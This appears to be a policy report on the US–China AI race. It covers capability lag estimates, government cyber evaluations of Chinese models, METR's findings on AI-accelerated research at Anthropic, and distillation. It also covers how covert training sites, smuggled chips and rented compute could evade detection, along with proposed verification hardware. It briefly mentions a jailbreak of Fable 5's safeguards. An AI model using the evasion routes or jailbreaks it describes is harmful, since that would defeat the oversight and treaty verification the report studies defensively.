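Other groups get different answers. Epoch AI, an American research group, has its own index of overall capability and tests cybersecurity separately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. The table shows their comparisons converted into months.

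| Who measured | When | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
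| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can tune a model to public questions, or the questions may have been in its training data. The estimated lag also varies by subject, but not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, while Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in cybersecurity than overall.

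Most of these figures also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. All of them leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says it is quite possible that the Chinese have very good models they have not shown. American laboratories certainly have some. The gap between the two countries could therefore be wider or narrower than any figure in the table.

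### What government testers found

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V4 Pro in April 2026 with test results that put it about two months behind the American frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it eight months behind. On a high-school mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 100%, but a test on which every good model scores near 100% cannot show which is ahead. On a private test that CAISI used, which asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

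CAISI combines the tests with a method that educators developed for exams. Each model gets one number for capability and each task gets one for difficulty:

probability of success = σ(capability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI then rescales capability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap better described by success rates than by "eight months". The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

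CAISI has some incentive to find Chinese models further behind, because it is also supposed to help secure American leadership in AI. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and foreign testers have reached similar conclusions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI found the same on its short cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to a model from November 2025.

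In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in 41 exercises on real browser flaws. The model never gained full control of its target, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the exercises on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). This is the best public evidence of a militarily useful task that only the leading state's models could do.

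In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released models in earlier tests had finished it six or seven times in ten. If Kimi's attempts are independent and its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts could therefore make up much of the difference, at least against a network like the simulated one, which had no defenders to notice the failures.

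By December, openly available models had become much more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new, better protected simulated networks. Neither model finished the hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same since July.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

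The leader's advantage in AI capability can grow even when its rivals' lag in months stays the same. Suppose that country A's best model has been gaining 20 points a month on CAISI's scale, and country B's is always six months behind. The gap is 120 points, which means A's model has twice the odds of B's of solving a given task. If A's pace doubles to 40 points a month and B keeps matching each of A's scores six months later, the gap will reach 240 points after six months.

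| Months since A sped up | A's score | B's score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,120 | 940 | 180 | 6 |
| 6 | 1,240 | 1,000 | 240 | 6 |
| 12 | 1,480 | 1,240 | 240 | 6 |

The capability gap doubles within six months, even though B stays the same length of time behind A. The odds that A's model solves any given task are now four times the odds for B's model. On tasks that B's model solves half the time, A's model therefore succeeds 80% of the time, up from 67%.

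The lag also responds slowly when B is falling behind. If B never speeds up, it takes six months to work through the scores that A reached before accelerating, and the lag stays at six months during that time. It then grows, reaching nine months at the end of the year. An agency that tracks only the lag would miss the change for half a year, so it should also record the gap in points and the leader's monthly gain.

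Epoch AI already reports the lag in both months and index points. It put the lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index, for October 2025, and at four months, or about 8 points, for early 2026. The changes are too small to support much of a conclusion, but reporting both units is good practice.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The leader's pace may have doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

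On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. At 1.4, a steady lag in the example above would mean a gap 40% wider, rather than twice as wide.

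METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it does not rule out the objection from Kapoor and colleagues that AI is advancing much more slowly on open-ended work.

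Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms, and it warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is fair, since Chinese competitors would read the same report, but it does not apply to a government agency that can keep secrets. An agency that wants to use METR's figure in a warning should ask to see the full version.

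Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

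Anthropic had given the public a calmer account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public statement in August, that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. On 10 November, Anthropic acknowledged in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress.

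A threshold of 2 is awkward for a warning system, because an estimate that ranges from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot clearly show whether it has been crossed. An agency could instead set several levels and respond to each one, starting with closer monitoring at 1.5. It should also avoid relying on staff's own estimates of the effect. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for using an employee survey, partly because earlier research had shown that people estimate such effects badly.

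Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even a three-month lead might then be decisive, and an agency would badly want to know whether Chinese laboratories were accelerating too. No outside evaluator has had comparable access to a Chinese laboratory. The public scores of Chinese models are a poor substitute because they are available only after the models are released.

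### How much China owes to distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do it with their own models, but American companies forbid customers from using it to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude, as Axios reports. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

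*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Everyone involved has an interest in the answer, because American companies have a stronger case for protection if China's models are copies, and Chinese companies would like credit for their own research.

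One test of whether Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models is how they fared after American companies made copying harder. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had saved face for the country's developers, 佘 (2026) admits that Chinese laboratories went quiet for about two months while the Americans tightened their defences. Many people took the silence as proof of copying, but 佘 presents the subsequent release of K3.1 Pro as the counterexample. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's lag at the release of the weights fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But K3.1 Pro came out only about six weeks after the agencies' accusation, so Moonshot could have trained it on answers it had collected earlier. Models released in the first half of 2027 will be a fairer test.

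A model's weaknesses might also be signs of copying. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits. This is plausible, because American companies block many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few good examples to learn from. GLM-5.2 counts against this explanation, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general.

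Chinese laboratories also do original work. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and training method, some of which outsiders can examine in the published model. In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier, which suggests a broad supply of skilled researchers. Access to chips also matters.

The evidence fits a mixed explanation, in which laboratories that could do good research without distillation use it to shorten their lag. How much they rely on it matters for forecasting, because a company that depends on copying has to wait for a stronger model to appear. It can follow closely but will struggle to overtake. If a Chinese model beat every American one on a private test of a hard skill, that would be strong evidence that China no longer needed to copy.

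### The DeepSeek surprise

On 27 January 2025, the American chip designer Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, close to $600 billion, after investors noticed DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasoned step by step before answering. DeepSeek had released R1 with open weights a week earlier.

People following DeepSeek had reason to expect R1. In May 2024 the company set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In November it put a preview of its reasoning model online and published mathematics scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, then two months old. In late December it released V3, the general model underneath R1. SemiAnalysis later scored V3 at 94.1 on a combined set of tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. The V3 report also put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, the figure that alarmed investors in January.

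Raschka estimates that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier, a longer lag than the 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the previous summer. R1 still drew more attention in January. DeepSeek's free app let ordinary users watch the model reason, and the app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart.

Prior beliefs seem to explain much of the failure to notice DeepSeek's progress. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI and security, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. Many in Washington also expected limits on chip exports to keep China well behind. People with these beliefs had little reason to read a technical report that DeepSeek released the day after Christmas. The US government also had no routine for testing such models, and CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek only at the end of September 2025.

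Investors then overreacted. The $5.6 million was not an estimate of DeepSeek's total spending, because it excluded earlier research and experiments, as the company stated in its own report. SemiAnalysis found that people made little use of R1 for economically valuable work, and Nvidia's shares recovered within months. An analyst who had tested V3 in December could have reported in advance that Chinese laboratories are months rather than years behind, and that cheap training runs do not mean demand for chips will collapse.

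Intelligence agencies may have underestimated foreign progress in AI again. In June 2026, Axios reported that China and Japan had closed in on the American frontier faster than the agencies anticipated. An agency can guard against this by recording the score it expects from each major foreign model before testing it, and by testing it within a week of release. If a country's models keep scoring higher than forecast, the analysts' assessment of that country's capability is out of date.

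### Several races

According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policies push Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most capable model.

Models also differ in price. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's results were less dramatic, with V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable small American model on five of seven tests but more expensive on the other two. A cheap model that is eight months old may be good enough for sorting invoices or checking parts on a production line. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of such repetitive work, and describes their long-run position as more a question of economics than of ability.

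China also competes on AI adoption. Its AI Plus plan, released in August 2025, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. That percentage is a weak indicator because officials can decide what counts as adoption, and those who have to meet the target will be tempted to count generously. The number of factory robots is harder to inflate. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, over half of the new installations worldwide, although many contain little modern AI.

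The revenue of AI companies gives a rough idea of how much American industry has adopted AI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. The same measure would understate adoption in China, where a factory can download a model without paying its developer. To compare the two countries, an agency needs surveys of how companies use AI and whether they keep using it after the first year.

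Armed forces publish limited information about their use of AI. China's military publishes some of its contract notices, and open-source researchers can count those that mention AI, but a contract may lead only to a single demonstration. Repeat orders and exercises in which ordinary units use the software are better evidence that a military has adopted it.

The most useful figure may be the delay between a model's release and its routine use by troops. Suppose country A's laboratories are six months ahead of country B's, but A's armed forces take 24 months to put a model into service and B's take 12. A's troops then use A's best model from two years ago, while B's troops use B's best model from one year ago, which was as good as A's best from 18 months ago. B's troops therefore have a model six months more advanced than the one A's troops use, even though every published test shows A ahead.

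## Chips, data centres and hidden projects

Testers can only examine models they can access. If a government trains a model in secret, outsiders have to look for the chips, buildings and electricity used to train it. Analysts can use this evidence to estimate the maximum amount of computation a site could put into a model. It is much less reliable for working out what the site's owner has actually trained, as Anthropic showed in December 2026 when it published figures for its own models.

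### Signs of a large project

A big data centre needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity, cooling equipment and skilled staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that it also needs many other specialised parts, so suppliers' records could help expose a hidden site. Some signs are hard to hide, but others are so easy to fake that a government could produce them just to impress a rival. The ratings below are rough judgements.

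| Sign | Can the owner hide it? | Can someone fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Hard when buying in bulk from the maker, easier through resellers | Announcing an order is cheap, taking delivery is not |
| Power supply | Hard on a public grid, easier inside an existing steelworks | Signing a contract is cheap, using the power costs millions |
| Cooling equipment | Hard at a large site above ground | Possible, but idle cooling towers give off no heat |
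| Construction | Hard to conceal, easy to pass off as something else | An empty building with a guarded fence is cheap |
| Staff | Hard if well-known researchers stop publishing and move house | Job adverts cost almost nothing |

Analysts can read too much into construction. For example, the commentary *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a military complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing, with signs of underground building, could conceal an AI data centre. No public evidence shows that it does. China would want guards and bunkers at a huge military headquarters with or without a secret AI project, so seeing them barely changes the odds that there is one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A power supply far beyond what offices and bunkers need would be better evidence.

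### From chips to training compute

Analysts estimate the most training that a site could do with a simple formula:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit. The site runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

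100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

The highest estimate of training compute in Epoch AI's database of models is about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The example site would need nine months to do that much computation.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, before cooling. Analysts often have to infer the number of chips at a site from an estimate of its power. The age of the chips matters because performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. A site with chips three years newer could therefore do about four times as much computing with the same electricity.

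The estimate also depends on utilisation and the length of the run. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and the run could last from 30 to 180 days, the same 100,000 chips could perform between 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^26 operations, a fifteenfold range even if the chip count is correct. An analyst should report the range, because a single figure such as 3 × 10^26 looks much more certain than it is.

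Even a steady draw of 130 MW does not prove that a building contains AI chips, because a state could run electric heaters in a decoy. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $57 million a year, which a large military could afford.

### What Anthropic's figures changed

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This gave outsiders a rare chance to check public estimates, which Kaplan said had typically been too high. The example site could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

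Anthropic's training runs were small even though its computing budget was large. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Assuming an hour on one chip costs $2, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Companies use most of their computing for other purposes, such as answering customers' requests and trying out ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes an earlier estimate that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority to final training runs.

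A site's size therefore limits what its owner could have trained there, but agencies cannot tell from it which models, if any, were trained. The owner of the example site might have trained one model using 3 × 10^26 operations, three smaller ones, or none.

Anthropic's statement also covers only most of its models. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If so, an agency that looks for large sites could still find the projects behind the most capable models, at least for now. Kaplan also writes that computing remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a country with far more of it can try out far more ideas.

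The figures pose a problem for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on training methods, even if training runs do not grow much.

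Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. It helps to forecast how strong the model will be at that point, whatever the size of the data centre. But it doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Outsiders also can't learn a model's pretraining loss unless the company publishes it. Anthropic and OpenAI have now both published theirs, but an agency should not expect a military laboratory to do the same.

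### How small a hidden site can be

Satellites are much better at detecting large data centres than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the test behind this figure, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed every smaller one in the sample, the largest of which was 3.2 MW.

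The difference is mostly in cooling. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building this small stands out. The table combines these descriptions with the formula above, again at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from above | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
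|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | About ten times as much of the same | 3 days | 29 days |

A site near the smallest size that satellites can detect could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months, which is more than most of the year's Claude models needed. The strict limits in proposed international agreements range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the lowest of these limits in a month, and satellites would probably not detect it.

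All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A government could put the chips underground and avoid the public grid. According to Scher and Thiergart, some aircraft carriers have reactors that generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a military could perhaps power the example site in secret. Baker and colleagues also think inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale frontier training requires, and examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

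An agency could use electricity records to list sites worth inspecting, but it would still need information from a spy or supplier, or a visit, to find out what is inside them. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single public study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. An agency can measure its own limit by asking its imagery analysts to find a sample of small data centres in its own country, without telling them where the sites are.

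### Counting and smuggling chips

Another approach is to count chips as they leave the factory and trace where they go. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

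The largest hidden cluster could contain roughly a million chips at most. At the speeds above, a cluster of that size could perform 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, but only if one owner had secretly acquired nearly every missing chip. It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings that hold only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large buildings.

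Smuggling is the obvious source of extra chips for a secret project in China, because the United States restricts exports of its best ones. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies.

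This is good evidence that chips get past the export controls, but it is weak evidence about whether a hidden frontier project exists. If those 56 chips were as fast as H100s, they would need about 140 years to perform 10^26 operations. A smuggler who supplies a secret military site is also unlikely to leave a contract that researchers can find.

American prosecutors allege smuggling on a much larger scale. According to Best AI Tools' *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen*, they say billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to front companies in Southeast Asia, which repackaged the servers and sent them to Hong Kong and mainland China. A surveillance video shows a defendant using a hair dryer to swap labels and serial number tags. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. If the allegations are right, smugglers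 could supply a project as large as the example site, and a matching serial number is weak evidence that a chip is at its recorded location.

Smuggled chips matter more if they end up in the same laboratory. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the amount of computing China can concentrate in one laboratory matters more than its national total. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. An agency that tracks smuggling should therefore record who received each shipment as well as the total.

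### Splitting the work, or renting it

A government could avoid building one conspicuous site by spreading its chips over many smaller ones. This is difficult because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites. With enough progress of this kind, a state could replace one site of 100,000 chips with 100 sites of 1,000 chips, each with cooling like a supermarket's.

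Nobody has publicly come close to training a frontier model on a decentralised network. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cited an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world. These figures make secret networks of home computers less worrying, but a state with its own AI chips and fast private cables between its sites would face a much easier engineering problem. If it spread the work across a hundred sites, it would still need a building crew and guards for each one, and any of these people might reveal the project.

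Renting computing would be simpler for a hidden project than importing chips and building a data centre. Anthropic and Google rent computing from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, so a data centre's owner may not be its user. Chinese companies can likewise reach restricted American chips through cloud providers in third countries. Satellites and customs officers wouldn't detect this, because no chips cross a border and no new building appears. The evidence is in the provider's records of who paid and how many chips they used at once. An agency should find out in advance which providers would share these records, and whether the law in each country allows it.

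A secret project can run at a publicly known site. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* points out that companies use their best models internally for months before outsiders learn of them. A government could similarly train a secret military model in a well-known commercial data centre, among thousands of ordinary computing jobs, and satellite images of the building would look the same as before. Staff are probably the best source of information in this case, because they know what the chips are being used for.

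### How long a project could stay secret

A hidden project is at risk of discovery for much longer than its training run lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of discovery in any month is 5%. A three-month run then has a 14% chance of being discovered. If the owners also spend 15 months buying chips and building the site, the chance over the whole 18 months is 60%. Discovery during construction is also more useful, because once the owners have a trained model they can copy it and move it elsewhere. Owners who rent an existing site avoid most of those 15 months.

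AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. The plan relies heavily on finding covert projects. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The planners expect such a project to progress slowly because it has so little computing power, and they think it will very likely be discovered. They expect to be much more confident of that by 2040, partly thanks to better lie detectors.

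backslashN's objection is that the plan could publish better training methods safely only if inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous, and the published methods help them too. Nesov's reply is that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Nobody outside the laboratories can settle that yet, but Anthropic's figures make the objection stronger than it was in July, when the plan came out.

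### Chips that report on themselves

Since small sites are hard to find, several researchers would rather track chips from the time they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few companies can make them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors registered every new chip and followed it to a monitored site, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement, though 20 million of those already exist.

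Some of the reporting could also be built into the chips. Each chip could prove roughly where it is by using a secret key to answer a signal, though anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small guarantee processor that could produce verifiable statements about what the AI chip has done, or block forbidden uses. The processor and the chip would sit in an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it.

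Rival states would have to trust the guarantee processor's design. People have long suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and China would surely suspect it of weakening an American guarantee processor too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own processor to the same specification, with both installed in every device. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. As an example, they say this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

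Inspectors would also have to check the factories. If a factory had sabotaged 1,000 devices and inspectors examined one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one sabotaged device. With 100 sabotaged devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Random checks would therefore work fairly well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to train a model in secret. They would do little against theft, because copying a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie note.

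Other proposals would work with existing chips, as long as inspectors know where the chips are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes passive taps on a cluster's optical cables. Inspectors could check the recorded traffic against what the operator had declared. The aim is to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of an undeclared job. Neither side would need to trust a processor made by the other. Development is expected to take a small team of engineers roughly a few months. The sample rules in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would have developers report their models during and after training, and lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved version with an independent body. Inspectors could later confirm that nobody had swapped the model, without having seen it in advance.

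## States cutting off access to AI models

Most countries have no frontier AI project. Their hospitals, banks and ministries pay for access to American models or download Chinese ones, so a decision in Washington or Beijing can deprive them of AI they rely on. In June 2026, a US government order cut allies off from two leading models for 18 days.

A supplier's government gains leverage when a cut-off would badly hurt the customer country and finding a replacement would take a long time. It may never have to state the threat, because a minister in the customer country who knows that its banks all rely on one foreign model may give way in an unrelated trade dispute. The leverage also depends on how people get the model. Access over the internet can end within hours, but a downloaded copy keeps working, and a foreign government can only withhold later versions.

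### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public only days earlier. Mythos 5 itself was available only to selected defenders, because it was good at finding software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

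The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The second provision also applies only to particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

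Lutnick's letter gave no detailed reason. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Amazon's chief executive had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Officials feared that adversaries would use it. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Anthropic replied that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Nearly 80 cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the order.

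The worry was reasonable, but the public evidence that Fable added to the danger is weak. The New York Times reported that some officials involved later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading. If attackers could get the same results from other models, the order mainly hurt defenders.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Fable returned on 1 July with additional filters against jailbreaks.

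### How allies interpreted it

French President Emmanuel Macron told other G7 leaders that the American reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist", Grenada Chronicle reports. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Many Europeans called it a "kill switch".

The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) places the June order in a series of American cut-offs. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an order by President Trump, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council considers the June order a deliberate move against foreigners, meant partly to stop Chinese developers from distilling the models.

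The law professor Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. The White House reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When that failed, export control was the strongest legal tool available, and export law distinguishes people by nationality. The United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, while Americans could use it freely at home.

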